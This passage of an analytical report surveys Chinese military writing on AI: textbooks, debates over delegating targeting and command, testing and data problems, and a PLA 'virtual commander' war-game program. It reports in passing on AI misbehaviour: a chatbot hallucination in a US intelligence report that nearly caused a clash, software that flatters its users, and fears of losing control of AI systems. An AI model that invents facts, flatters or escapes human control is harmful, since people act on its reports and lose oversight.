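The Academy's journal *China Military Science*, which also accepts contributors from outside the Academy, took up AI early. In April 2016, a few weeks after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, it published a summary of a workshop on the match and on machine intelligence in command decisions.

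### Two publishers, one title

The Academy and the National Defence University have both published textbooks called *The Science of Military Strategy*. According to Wuthnow's article for the Jamestown Foundation, the Academy's editions date from 1987, 2001 and 2013. The university published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the latter in 2017 and 2020. The 2020 text, which has the most on AI, comes from the university, not the Academy.

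Puranen and Kukkola credit the 2013 edition to the National Defence University, whereas Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022) correctly names the Academy. The error matters here because the 2013 edition belongs to an earlier debate. It lists materials, energy and information as the three essentials of war and predicts that future wars will be "informatized", with cyberattacks paralysing the enemy's chain of command. A defence white paper placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon" only in 2019.

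The Academy may not publish another edition. Wuthnow reports that PLA contacts have suggested the university will now deal with strategy and the Academy with the lower levels of war. The textbooks for those levels are old. When he wrote in 2021, the latest edition of the university's *Science of Campaigns* was from 2006, long before the PLA had a theory of intelligentized war.

### What the 2020 textbook adds

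Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then the university's deputy commandant, led the team that coordinated the 452-page text. According to its postscript, the text was revised partly because the form of warfare was shifting towards intelligentization. Wuthnow compared the text with the 2017 version and found a new passage in the chapter on war planning about the "rapid development of military intelligentization" and how "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent".

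Most of the chapters on the separate services now also call for intelligentized capabilities. The navy chapter, which in 2017 dealt with mechanized and informatized systems, calls for "intelligentized equipment", and a new chapter on logistics calls for "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities". According to Puranen and Kukkola, the textbook also notes that drones already carried out a third of American strikes, and expresses the hope that China could leap from a trailing to a leading position even if only a small part of its forces were intelligentized.

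This material covers what an officer should ask for, but not when he should let a machine fire. The 2020 revision's new section about people is about wartime political work, which involves unifying soldiers' thinking, raising their spirit and guarding them against enemy psychological warfare. Wuthnow describes people in an intelligentized war as soldiers whose loyalty the Party has to secure, not as operators who check a machine's output.

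None of the 25 chapter titles refers to testing weapons or software. The passages on AI that Wuthnow and the two Finnish-based scholars report do not mention failed trials, error rates or any standard a system must meet before units receive it.

The lack of test procedures in the book is weak evidence about how the PLA tests, because a book on strategy would not be expected to include them. Still, its readers are senior officers, and they would not learn from these passages to ask a supplier for test results.

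Foreign writers disagree about the book's standing. *In Their Own Words*, a translation series from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, calls it a "capstone document" on China's current strategy. Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) goes further, treating it as doctrine that makes intelligentized war the dominant model of future conflict. The sentence Wuthnow quotes doesn't support this, because it describes intelligentized *features* of informatized wars. Mayer also writes that the PLA treats AGI as an extension of intelligentization rather than an ethical dilemma, but cites a journal article from 2024, which isn't evidence of what a textbook taught in 2020.

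Mayer observes, more usefully, that the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not to give subordinates more freedom. If that is right, junior officers would lose decisions to machines well before generals did.

### Which decisions Academy authors would hand over

Three Academy researchers, Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun, proposed much the same in *PLA Daily* in April 2019. Iida summarises how they divide authority between tactics, campaigns (linked operations with a common aim) and strategy.

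| Level | What AI may decide | What humans keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Targets and permission to attack, above all in air, missile and network defence | Direct command in politically sensitive cases, for special objectives and in complex environments |
| Campaigns | Part of the planning, assignment of tasks, choice of targets and allocation of resources | The remainder |
| Strategy | Nothing, since AI only assists | Personnel, when fighting starts and ends, and weapons that could cause mass casualties |

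Yuan and colleagues want humans to keep the final decision at the strategic level even if AI improves rapidly. The tactical row is surprisingly permissive for a newspaper that puts so much emphasis on the commander, because permission to attack is the decision most people have in mind when they hear that a human will decide.

The exceptions are hard to apply. Suppose an air-defence battery near a civilian flight path detects a fast object during a crisis. The case is politically sensitive and the environment is complex, so a human should command directly. But the battery has perhaps twenty seconds to respond, and such short response times are the authors' reason for giving AI the authority. Iida's summary contains no rule for choosing between human command and AI authority in such a case.

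It also mentions only human failure. The researchers want to prevent command failures caused by people reacting too slowly, but they don't discuss what happens when the software reacts quickly and wrongly.

Other authors set different limits on machine decision-making. In January 2019 Li Minghai, of the National Defence University, described three kinds of "intelligentized decisions" in the same newspaper. In the first, people make the decisions that need some artistry and machines process the data. In the second, a "cloud brain" connects scattered units, directs them and repairs its own network after a cyberattack. In the third, AI would make strategic decisions without human involvement, if neural networks advanced far enough for it to deepen its self-awareness. In April, by contrast, Wang Ronghui, of the Army Academy of Armored Forces, argued that machines cannot surpass human creativity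 and that people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare".

Iida found no consensus in this debate, or even a settled term for decisions that people and machines make together. Iida attributes the differences in the wider debate about intelligentized war partly to expectations about technology. Writers who think AI will soon match human intelligence foresee a wholly new kind of war, while those who expect slow progress foresee better computers.

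### Hu and Sun's three phases

Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng attached a timetable to such expectations in a book published in 2021. Puranen and Kukkola, who summarise it, don't identify the two men's employer, so the book counts as Chinese military theory and not as an Academy text. It divides intelligentization into three phases:

- In the "germinating" phase, which peaks by 2030, AI handles routine tasks such as analysing intelligence.
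- In the "developed" phase, around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms fight increasingly outside the loop of their human commanders.
- In the "mature" phase, at some undefined later time, AGI takes charge of entire formations and decides independently how to design and conduct operations.

The task of destroying artillery hidden in a forest shows how the three phases differ. In the first phase, software marks likely guns in thousands of aerial photographs, and an officer checks them and orders a strike. In the second, the officer sends a swarm of drones into the forest with orders to destroy artillery, and the drones choose what to hit. In the third, the system commanding the division decides whether the guns are worth attacking. Chinese researchers have so far reported an AI commander only in the laboratory.

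Hu and Sun expect this largely for economic reasons. A drone needs no pressurised cockpit, and once it is fully autonomous, its maker can copy the software into the next drone instead of training another operator. Chinese authors add that machines withstand radiation and extreme acceleration and feel neither fear nor fatigue. These are good reasons to want autonomous weapons, but they are not evidence that the weapons will recognise a gun hidden under camouflage netting.

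The timetable has the same gap. The phases, at least as Puranen and Kukkola report them, have dates but no tests for moving from one to the next. An engineer would take humans out of a swarm's control loop after the swarm had passed a trial, whether that happened in 2035 or 2070.

Some of these forecasts are too vague to check even after the date has passed. A Chinese author named He estimated in 2023 that unmanned systems would make up 30 per cent of Russia's forces by 2025 and 60 per cent of America's by 2030, but these shares depend on what is counted. An army with 1,000 tanks and 100,000 cheap drones is 99 per cent unmanned by number of vehicles but almost entirely manned by cost.

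### From operator to designer

"Hybrid intelligence" is the Chinese term for a person and an AI system forming a command together. Proponents argue that sensors produce more data than any staff can read, so learning algorithms have to sort it. The commander then states a broad objective, the system offers several plans, and he picks one and develops it. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors, whom Iida cites, call the result a "command brain". They describe older command software as an external tool of the human brain and future software as an extension of it.

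When software selects the plans a commander sees, it is difficult to say who decided. A commander who picks the second of three plans has made a real choice, but only from the plans the software kept. If it left out the option of waiting a day, he may never think of it.

Chinese authors also expect people to move away from the fighting, first to supervise machines operating beside them, such as a "loyal wingman" drone that accompanies a crewed aircraft, and later to work in the rear as designers, managers and commanders of machine formations. An operator sees a truck on his screen and fires. A supervisor watches twenty drones and can call one off. A designer specifies weeks beforehand which area the drones may search, what counts as a military truck and when they must turn back. The designer also makes decisions, but he never sees the truck, and he learns only afterwards if his definition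 also fits a water tanker.

Some theorists welcome this distance. Pang Hongliang, of the National Defence University, predicted in 2018 that great powers would fight mainly with robots, at sea or in deserts, where they could spare civilians and manage escalation more easily. But he also expected cheaper wars to make states more willing to use force, especially against weaker ones.

### *China Military Science* in 2026

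The Academy's journal covered automated decisions again in the summer of 2026. Syzov (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, describes two articles from the issue current in late August. His report, on the Ukrainian site Internetua, appears to be translated from a Bloomberg story.

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote one of the two articles. He wants the PLA to collect vast amounts of combat data and display the battlefield in real time. Algorithms should then produce optimal plans, and AI should automate decisions as events unfold. He also wants the PLA to work with machines to outpace an opponent in awareness, command and psychological warfare. In the other article, scholars from his university and the National University of Defence Technology recommend stronger human-machine decision-making,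 in which algorithms help commanders process information and develop their plans.

The second proposal is ordinary decision support. Zhu's goes further if "automate" is accurate, but the word has probably been translated from Chinese through English and Ukrainian. He may mean software that redirects radars when one is destroyed, or software that orders a brigade to attack. Syzov doesn't report which decisions Zhu means, or whether either article discusses errors and testing.

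In a planning program, the "optimal" plan is the one with the best score. The plan that takes a hill fastest is rarely the one that loses the fewest soldiers, so the result depends on the score somebody chose before the program ran. A commander who doesn't know what the score measures can't tell whether the top-ranked plan is best for his purpose.

These articles deserve more attention than an old newspaper column because they appeared after the new rules on military theory described by Tang took effect, and because Zhu runs a military university. Xi had called in July for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI, though the articles may have been finished before he spoke.

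They also make Hu and Sun's timetable look slow. Zhu is asking for automated decisions with four years left in the "germinating" phase, and American forces have already used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran.

### Whether the forecasts break the promise

The newspaper's reasoning can be read as ruling out what the theorists predict. If only a person can bear responsibility for war in 2026, the same will be true in 2070, when Hu and Sun's general AI may be designing operations on its own. Yet the newspaper also printed Li Minghai's forecast of decisions made without humans.

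The opposite reading is that the promise applies only to today's AI. The newspaper's December 2024 article also argued for keeping the commander because AI has no self-awareness. Li made his forecast depend on AI deepening its self-awareness, so the two statements agree that machine command requires self-awareness and might be possible with it. An officer can also expect swarms to escape human control without wanting them to. Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei, two of the authors, seem to have seen no conflict between the two positions. They helped to write a *PLA Daily* article on what would stay the same in intelligentized war, which Iida lists among the defences of the human role. A week later, in January 2020, the same newspaper carried their "command brain" article on what would change.

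Neither reading fits Yuan and his Academy colleagues, who are the most explicit of all. They would have humans make strategic decisions however good AI becomes. But in 2019 they were ready to let machines choose targets and permit attacks, so their commitment to human control never covered most tactical decisions.

Their division by level probably explains more of this literature than a division by date. Hu and Sun's swarms of the 2050s are compatible with a promise that humans remain in charge of war, since people could still decide whether to fight. The mature phase might be too, as long as the AI commands formations and not the state. Only Li's last stage, in which machines make strategy, is clearly incompatible. A Chinese official could therefore truthfully say that humans remain in charge of war even if no person had approved a particular strike. Zhu's automated decisions would fit the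 promise in this narrow sense if he means shooting down missiles, but not if he means choosing when to start a war.

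## Trust and testing in Chinese defence journals

Chinese engineers and military academics use specialist journals to discuss how to find out whether an intelligent weapon works, a subject the strategy textbooks seem to skip. Two American surveys cover much of what they wrote between 2020 and mid-2025. Bresnick read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025 for RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

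The two surveys report similar technical worries but differ on whether Chinese military authors fear escalation and loss of control, mostly because the surveys cover different journals.

### Doubts about AI from 2020 to 2022

Of the 130 articles Bresnick reviewed, 59 discuss obstacles to military AI, and people affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these. More authors worked at the National University of Defence Technology than at any other institution, and the journal *National Defense Technology* published nine of the 59, more than any other journal. Over three-quarters appeared in publications run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the state, so official editors evidently did not object to such doubts.

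Bresnick lists 20 separate concerns about trusting AI. Eight are about explainability, the "black-box" problem that *PLA Daily* also raised. Four are about predictability, three reliability, two robustness, two controllability and one bias. The list is a better guide to the range of concerns than to how common they are, because a few articles supply many of the entries. Bresnick cites Zeng Zilin's article on the American military's adoption of AI for five of the 20 and Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang's article on autonomous weapons arms control for another four.

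Zeng warned that neural networks trained on too little data cope badly with new situations and are open to "adversarial samples", inputs designed to cause a mistake. A pattern painted on the roof of a truck, for instance, might make a program identify it as a bus. Zeng and others also considered AI "weak", meaning that it suited narrow tasks with clear limits but was poor at abstract ideas and independent reasoning. They wrote before ChatGPT, and that judgement is out of date. The worry about deception still applies, and PLA authors were still writing about it in 2024.

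Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang, who wrote about military communication networks, thought that users might trust AI too little and reject recommendations they could not understand. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun feared over-reliance and "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's answer because a machine gave it. The same staff officer might ignore a correct warning from a new program in its first week and accept a false one six months later, when he has got used to it. To trust the program the right amount, he would have to know how often it is wrong and in what conditions.

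### Strikes on civilians and friendly forces

Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting argued that AI can only calculate, and therefore cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. Chen Weijun and two co-authors, writing about air-to-surface weapons, found that it is hard to distinguish military from civilian ships in crowded waters.

Engineers could test whether the software can tell fishing boats from patrol boats by showing it thousands of images of them and counting the mistakes. It is much less clear how to test whether a system can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender, since he may still be wearing his uniform and standing next to his rifle. Better sensors might help the software distinguish the boats, but they would do little to help it recognise a surrender.

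Bresnick also concludes that the writers fear strikes on friendly forces. But he names no article that describes how one would happen, so the evidence for this fear is thinner than for the others.

### Where the data would come from

Writing about naval gunnery in 2020, Qian Guixin and Sheng Da of the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the PLA still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. This introduced errors and kept other units from using the data to train their own systems. Qian and Sheng recommended working with commercial data-processing firms, which they expected to be cheaper and to produce better training data.

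In 2022, Li Boxia and three co-authors described a larger problem that digitising the records would not solve. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real battle. Even battle data would be hard to label, partly because of enemy deception, which also worried the writers in *PLA Daily*.

The remedies in Bresnick's articles mostly try to get more out of few examples:

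- Li Boxia and colleagues wanted research on "parallel systems", which would be used to tune algorithms for environments that nobody has yet recorded.
- Zeng suggested transfer learning, in which engineers start from a model trained on a similar task, and proposed adding human knowledge in a form that machines can use.
- Chen Qian and Wei Feiming, who worked on the guidance that steers a weapon in the last part of its flight, proposed simulating data from several kinds of sensor and stretching small datasets.

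Transfer learning can carry over irrelevant associations from the earlier training data. A model first trained on photographs of merchant ships in harbour will recognise hulls after a few hundred pictures of warships, but it may also have learned to associate ships with nearby cranes.

The data shortage persisted in 2024 and 2025. Wang and colleagues cite work on underwater systems, where sensors are limited and there are few datasets, and on air combat, where complex engagements are rare. Yong, Li and Dong (2025) supplemented real data with synthetic data and combined their algorithms with ideas from game theory, which gives the simulated opponent's actions some rationale. Other researchers adjusted existing models with small samples or chose models with fewer parameters. These methods can all improve a system's performance on the data its developers have, but they cannot show how far a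 real battle would differ from those data.

### Why learned systems are hard to test

The writers Bresnick studied broadly agreed that nobody should trust an intelligent weapon without testing it, and several doubted that the PLA could test one properly. Xue Ying and Fang Chao, of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that even measuring a system's intelligence is difficult. Niu and Wang argued that future wars are too complex for anyone to test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, and that the tests themselves may be dangerous.

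A rough calculation supports Niu and Wang. If a weapon has a probability *p* of serious failure each time it is used, and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Armies will not fire that many expensive missiles in testing.

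Simulation is the usual solution. In *Digital equipment testing in the context of IT-based warfare*, Zhong, Zhang and Wu (2024) of PLA Unit 63966 in Beijing propose replacing some live trials with digital ones. They divide a test into subsystems, build digital models of the terrain and other conditions, and repeatedly model, test and verify to make the models more credible. They tried this on one unnamed piece of equipment and found the digital tests quicker, cheaper and easier to run than live tests.

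The verification step needs something real to compare the model with. The PLA can measure a radar's range outdoors, but it can't test a recognition program in a battle against American forces, so a simulation of that battle depends on what its designers imagine. Li Boxia and colleagues were less impressed by the savings from simulation, complaining that simulations are slow and expensive.

*国外电子战装备作战试验的发展及启示* (Wang Zhi, 2019), an article on how foreign armies test electronic-warfare equipment, argues that such equipment needs trials in a realistic battlefield environment because its purpose is to work against an enemy's equipment. Opponents also adapt, so a jammer that defeats last year's radar may not defeat next year's. The article is not about AI, but its argument applies to any program that an enemy will try to fool.

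Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou studied how to evaluate missile seekers, the sensors in a missile's nose that find the target, when an enemy is jamming them. In one of the more precise proposals that Bresnick found, they called for China to develop standard datasets for testing missiles that use AI. With a standard dataset, the PLA could compare two suppliers' seekers on the same task. But the dataset would contain only previously recorded jamming, and a supplier who had seen it could tune its seeker to pass. Testers would have to keep part of the dataset secret and regularly add new jamming techniques, preferably ones invented by people whose job is to defeat the seeker.

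A weapon also depends on other equipment. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang wanted everyone from device manufacturers and network suppliers to the final users to test their own part rigorously before connecting it to the others. Testing each part separately is necessary but not enough. If a chain has five components that each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only about 77 per cent of the time. Some faults also appear only after the parts are connected. A drone that flies well alone may collide with its neighbours when 50 of them try to avoid the same missile, so testers have to test it both alone and in the swarm.

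### Missing standards and scattered results

Xu Chenhua, who proposed a system of standards for intelligent weapons in 2020, thought that work on standardising them was at an early stage. Guo Yongjin and Ju Hongbin complained that unmanned maritime equipment was being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions". These writers wanted standards for algorithms, data, networks and the tests themselves, and some asked for special test sites for unmanned equipment.

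Some of these standards would only make equipment compatible. For example, a common data format lets a drone send its pictures to a ship but does not make the drone better at recognising what is in them. For reliability, the PLA would need standards that state how many errors of each kind it will tolerate. The proposals Bresnick describes do not include such limits.

PLA engineers have done more about sharing results. *Standardization Practice of Test Data Exchange and Sharing of Aviation Equipment* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a type of equipment whose many trials had left a huge amount of data that others could hardly use. Nobody had settled which data could be exchanged, the coding was inconsistent, and there were no rules for connecting the databases. Ye and colleagues, most of whom belong to PLA Unit 95910, wrote standards for all three and built a platform. Wang and colleagues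 report that Ding and Cui (2025) proposed another platform, for equipment test data from many sources.

This work may matter more for reliability than most of the theory. If one unit finds in trials that a sensor fails in sea fog but doesn't share the results, another unit will have to rediscover the fault, possibly in combat.

### Hallucinations and errors no human would make

In 2024 and 2025, Chinese military authors were also writing about generative AI. In March 2025, Hu Jianxin urged readers of *PLA Daily* to guard against "AI hallucinations", in which a model presents something false as fact. Wang and colleagues report that many academic researchers in the PLA share this concern, but they cite Hu's newspaper column for this.

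The review also reports a fear that AI will make errors unlike those of people, and that users will overlook or underestimate these errors because they are hard to imagine. It cites no specific author for this. A tired analyst may confuse two ships with similar names, and his superior knows to check for that. A program might identify the ship correctly but invent its cargo, and the superior may not check the cargo after seeing that the program got the harder part right.

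Errors of this kind also get past testers, who tend to write tests for the mistakes they would make themselves.

Other authors described errors that come from narrow or corrupted information. Yuan and Zhao (2024) warned of "information cocoons", in which an algorithm's choices lead users to overlook other sources and explanations. Zeng and Li (2024) pointed out that an enemy can add to the fog of war by feeding AI systems fake signals, maps and videos. Bai, Zhang and Fang (2024) worried about backdoors, hidden ways into a system that an enemy might use. Researchers at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are. It is the closest thing to a test procedure in RAND's discussion of these dangers.

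The Chinese writers RAND reviewed also have doubts about the people who use AI. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued in 2024 that users of a model must ask suitable questions, understand its limits and settle who is accountable. Others proposed a standard curriculum of AI courses and a library of teaching cases on tasks that people and machines perform together. Y. Li and colleagues (2025) suggested sending PLA personnel to work temporarily on large national construction projects that use AI, to gain practical experience before returning to their units.

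Such a posting would teach an officer how to operate the software and perhaps when to doubt it, but nobody on a building site is trying to deceive the software as an enemy would. The case library might do more good if it included failures, such as a real recommendation that looked sensible but was wrong, and that someone who knew what to look for could have caught. The PLA would then have to record its failures and let students read about them.

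### Why RAND found so little about escalation

Most of the writers Bresnick cites believed that emerging technologies could damage strategic stability, roughly the condition in which nuclear powers have no strong reason to strike first. They expected more pre-emptive strikes, arms races and crises that leaders would struggle to contain. Some feared that people would lose control of AI systems. Takagi's survey of *PLA Daily* in 2023 also found fears of escalation. However, Wang and colleagues found little in their material about escalation, instability, uncontrolled AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

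| | Bresnick | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020–2022 | January 2024–July 2025 |
| Material | 130 journal articles, 59 of them on obstacles | More than 100 journal articles and news pieces |
| Selection | Database search for AI together with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability | 16 mainly technical journals, plus keyword searches of news media |
| Authors | PLA, defence industry and civilian universities | Mainly the PLA and its research institutions |
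| Escalation | A worry for most of the authors cited | Relatively little |

Bresnick's search terms explain much of the difference. He used seven pairs of keywords, six of which combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. An article with "strategic stability" in its title will almost certainly discuss escalation. The articles he found are therefore good evidence that Chinese experts had such worries, but not of how common the worries were in Chinese military writing as a whole.

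RAND's 16 journals were likely to produce the opposite result. They include *Acta Automatica Sinica*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, which publish methods for tracking ships or steering swarms. An engineer describing a better way to keep 20 drones in formation has no particular reason to discuss nuclear crises. None of the seven journals that appeared most often among Bresnick's 59 articles is on RAND's list, although *Tactical Missile Technology* and a few others appear in both surveys.

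Many of the warnings about escalation came from journals of international relations, such as *Foreign Affairs Review* and *Global Review*, which RAND's list does not include. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun are affiliated with the PLA, but they published their concerns about escalation in *Foreign Affairs Review*. A survey of engineering journals would have missed them, even though they belong to the group RAND wanted to study. Bresnick's two entries on controllability depend on an article by Du Jin about crimes involving AI weapons and one by Zhang Guyue about the laws of war, neither of which appeared in a military journal.

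The difference in dates explains much less. In January 2025, midway through the period RAND covered, *PLA Daily* printed Rong and Hu's article warning that artificial general intelligence could make a first strike the best defence. Wang and colleagues themselves quote three researchers from the National University of Defence Technology who argued in 2024 that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action by "an individual hegemonic country", plainly the United States.

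That last example is a warning about American behaviour, and some of the earlier writing may draw on American ideas. One of Bresnick's reviewers noted that Chinese defence analysts rarely discuss cyberattacks escalating into armed conflict, and suspected that an author who did so was repeating an idea from American literature.

Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell why PLA researchers write so little about these dangers. The researchers may lack interest or fail to appreciate the risks. They may discuss the risks only in classified or internal journals. Or the PLA may regard at least some of the risks as a matter for civilian AI safety specialists.

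A subject's absence from these journals doesn't necessarily mean that the PLA is not interested in it. Wang and colleagues also found no PLA article specifically about making AI politically reliable, yet the Party can hardly be indifferent to this. Other parts of the Chinese government have introduced rules that penalise AI output for defaming the PLA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA takes political reliability for granted.

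An incident in 2026 fits the explanation that civilians deal with such risks. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an American intelligence report with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts, and then used AI to write the report. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was preparing when a closer review found the mistake, a hallucination that had nearly caused a clash between two nuclear powers.

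In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), the Chinese reaction came from analysts such as Shen Yi of Fudan University, a civilian institution. Shen saw a danger in putting speed ahead of verification. But one newspaper report can't show that officers ignored the incident, and officers have discussed other AI risks. Three months earlier, *PLA Daily* had called software that flatters its users a "severe threat", as Liu reported.

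### The official rules on testing

In February 2022, Xi Jinping signed a Central Military Commission regulation on how the PLA tests and assesses military equipment. CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022) calls it the fundamental rule for this work. The regulation has 56 articles in 11 chapters and took effect on 10 February.

According to *China introduces equipment testing guidelines* (Grevatt, 2022), the regulation covers equipment from development into service, with appraisals of a project's status, performance tests, combat trials, and assessments after installation and in service. It is also meant to align the standards by which the PLA judges its equipment, which several of Bresnick's authors wanted.

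Press Trust of India's *Chinese president Xi Jinping orders combat testing of military equipment* describes an emphasis on combat-oriented testing throughout a weapon's life. It quotes Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, as saying that weapons must be tested in realistic, diverse and complex battlefield environments. Sufficiently diverse tests would expose a recognition program that works in summer but fails in snow.

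The public accounts of the regulation mention "intelligentization" only as a general trend that testing should reflect. None describes requirements covering training data, acceptable error rates or attempts to deceive the software. An intelligent weapon presumably has to pass the same stages as any other, and nothing public suggests that the regulation treats software that learns as a special case. Many of the complaints in Bresnick's collection predate the regulation, so those are not evidence that it failed.

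Two later sets of rules are no more specific. Revised regulations on equipment research took effect on 1 March 2025. Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025) lists quality control, acceptance procedures and safety among their subjects but does not mention AI. The military standard GJB 3677B–2023 sets out how PLA representatives should inspect and accept equipment that the PLA has ordered or had repaired. It refers to standards on managing production batches and on statistical quality control, among others.

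These methods suit physical goods better than software. An inspector who checks 50 shells out of a batch of 500 learns something about the other 450. But 500 copies of a recognition program are identical, so he learns no more from checking 50 than from checking one. He would learn more by testing one copy in 50 different conditions.

In July 2026, Xi raised testing again at a study session of the Party's Political Bureau. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation" in a passage about combat capabilities, training and readiness. Shortly before that, he had asked for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies. He did not ask for separate tests of AI, though the equipment he wants tested would include some that uses it. The speech makes testing a priority but leaves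 the procedures to others.

For AI, the most useful part of the 2022 regulation may be the assessment of equipment already in service. A howitzer changes little in the months after its trials, but if engineers retrain a drone's recognition program, its earlier trial results may no longer apply, because the new version can make mistakes that the old one did not. No public account of the regulation mentions a new trial after retraining.

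## The PLA's virtual commander and other observable practice

Journals and regulations show what Chinese officers and engineers want from AI, but it is harder for outsiders to see what the PLA has built. Some of it appears in research papers, television footage and purchasing notices. The most ambitious example is a program that plays the highest-ranking commander in a computer war game.

Jia Chenxing, a senior engineer, and his colleagues developed this "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Their paper became public in May 2024, and Chen described it for the South China Morning Post in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025), apparently the same paper, appeared in the February 2025 issue of the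 journal *Command Control and Simulation*.

### Why the war games needed a commander

The PLA has plans for possible wars over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, and it tests them in simulations. Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, a repost of the newspaper's fuller text, explains why this was difficult. A simulated campaign rarely goes to plan. If the enemy sinks three transports on the first morning, for instance, a very senior officer has to decide whether the second wave still sails, and the PLA has few such officers with time for war games. Jia's team thought that its joint simulations gave poor results because nobody, human or machine, was filling this role.

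The virtual commander has full authority over the simulated forces of every service. No one intervenes as it looks for new threats, makes plans and changes them when the battle goes badly. A general who spent two days on each run would need 400 days to play the same plan 200 times, while a program can repeat it as often as computing power allows.

Jia and colleagues call this "man-not-in-loop" simulation, meaning that the experiment runs unattended. The phrase resembles the one for weapons with a human out of the loop, but here all casualties are simulated.

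### A program that decides like a person

Jia and colleagues based their design on the theory of naturalistic decision-making, which describes how experienced people decide under time pressure. A fire chief at a burning house, for example, seldom lists his options. He recognises the fire as similar to one he has fought before and does what worked then, unless he sees a reason not to. The team could instead have built a program that compares thousands of options and picks the one with the best score.

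The virtual commander works in much the same way. It searches its memory for a similar situation, adapts the earlier solution and accepts a plan that is good enough. If the enemy attacks its left flank, and the right answer in the closest remembered case was to send the reserves there, it will probably send them again. If the attack is a feint, the enemy intended that resemblance, and the program has made a mistake that human commanders also make.

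The team also gave its commander a personality, which the researchers can adjust. By default, it is that of an experienced and brilliant strategist who stays calm and never acts on impulse. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* also says the program imitates particular generals, such as the daring Peng Dehuai. In the fuller newspaper text, however, Peng and the cautious Lin Biao are only examples of how much real commanders differ.

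The researchers imitated forgetting by limiting how much knowledge the program can store. When the store is full, the program discards some of it. This is a crude copy of human weakness, because a tired general may remember everything and still misread a map, or refuse to abandon a plan he argued for in front of his superiors. The default personality leaves out most of these failings. A plan that works under a commander who is always calm may fail under a frightened one, so the PLA would learn more by running each plan with several personalities, including bad ones.

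How well the program imitates a real commander is unknown. In the abstract, the researchers present a framework and a set of models and call the result a feasible solution, but they mention no comparison with human officers. They could test the program by giving it and 20 generals the same situations and asking other officers to guess which orders came from the program. Even a perfect imitation would reproduce the decisions of officers who have hardly any experience of war.

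### What the Party's command rules out

Chen writes that China forbids AI from leading the armed forces, and cites the principle that "the Party commands the gun". The phrase comes from Mao Zedong, who added that the gun must never command the Party. In practice, only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA.

The principle also shapes command inside units. According to Air University's *Building the Next Generation of Chinese Military Leaders*, a commander and a political officer lead each unit as equals and share responsibility for its orders. A machine could draft an order, but both officers would have to answer for it, the political officer chiefly on the Party's behalf. The second officer's approval makes the check stronger if the two judge the order separately, but adds very little if both rely on the same program.

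The rule determines who may order the army into action, but not who or what selects a target such as a truck on a road. A drone that attacks on its own during an operation ordered by the Commission is still, in a sense, carrying out the Party's command. Chen reports that front-line drones and robot dogs are gaining more freedom of movement and the power to fire, while people keep command at headquarters. This matches the division that Yuan and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science proposed in 2019, but Chen names no order, unit or weapon to support the claim. EurAsian Times presents the same passage as a forecast.

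NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* raises the possibility that China's leaders would want AI in command to guard against disloyal officers. A related dispute surfaced in November 2026. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in *PLA Daily* say drone warfare moves too fast for the Chinese chain of command, and point to Delta, the software Ukrainian forces use to share a picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves.

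If the analysts are right, the Party can speed up its drones by trusting either a captain or software whose limits headquarters sets beforehand. A captain might disobey. Software won't, but it may do something nobody foresaw, which a leadership that fears surprises also has reason to dislike. So the principle fairly clearly rules out a machine at the top of the PLA, but leaves open much of what happens at lower levels.

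It is less clear that the principle explains why the virtual commander stays in a laboratory. The researchers' abstract does not mention danger or confinement. It describes a component for a simulator, which has no real troops to command. The image of a caged AI comes from the newspaper. Press accounts of Chinese military papers need some care. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputes the same newspaper's account of another journal article, on using large language models to interpret a battlefield.

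### From the war game to headquarters

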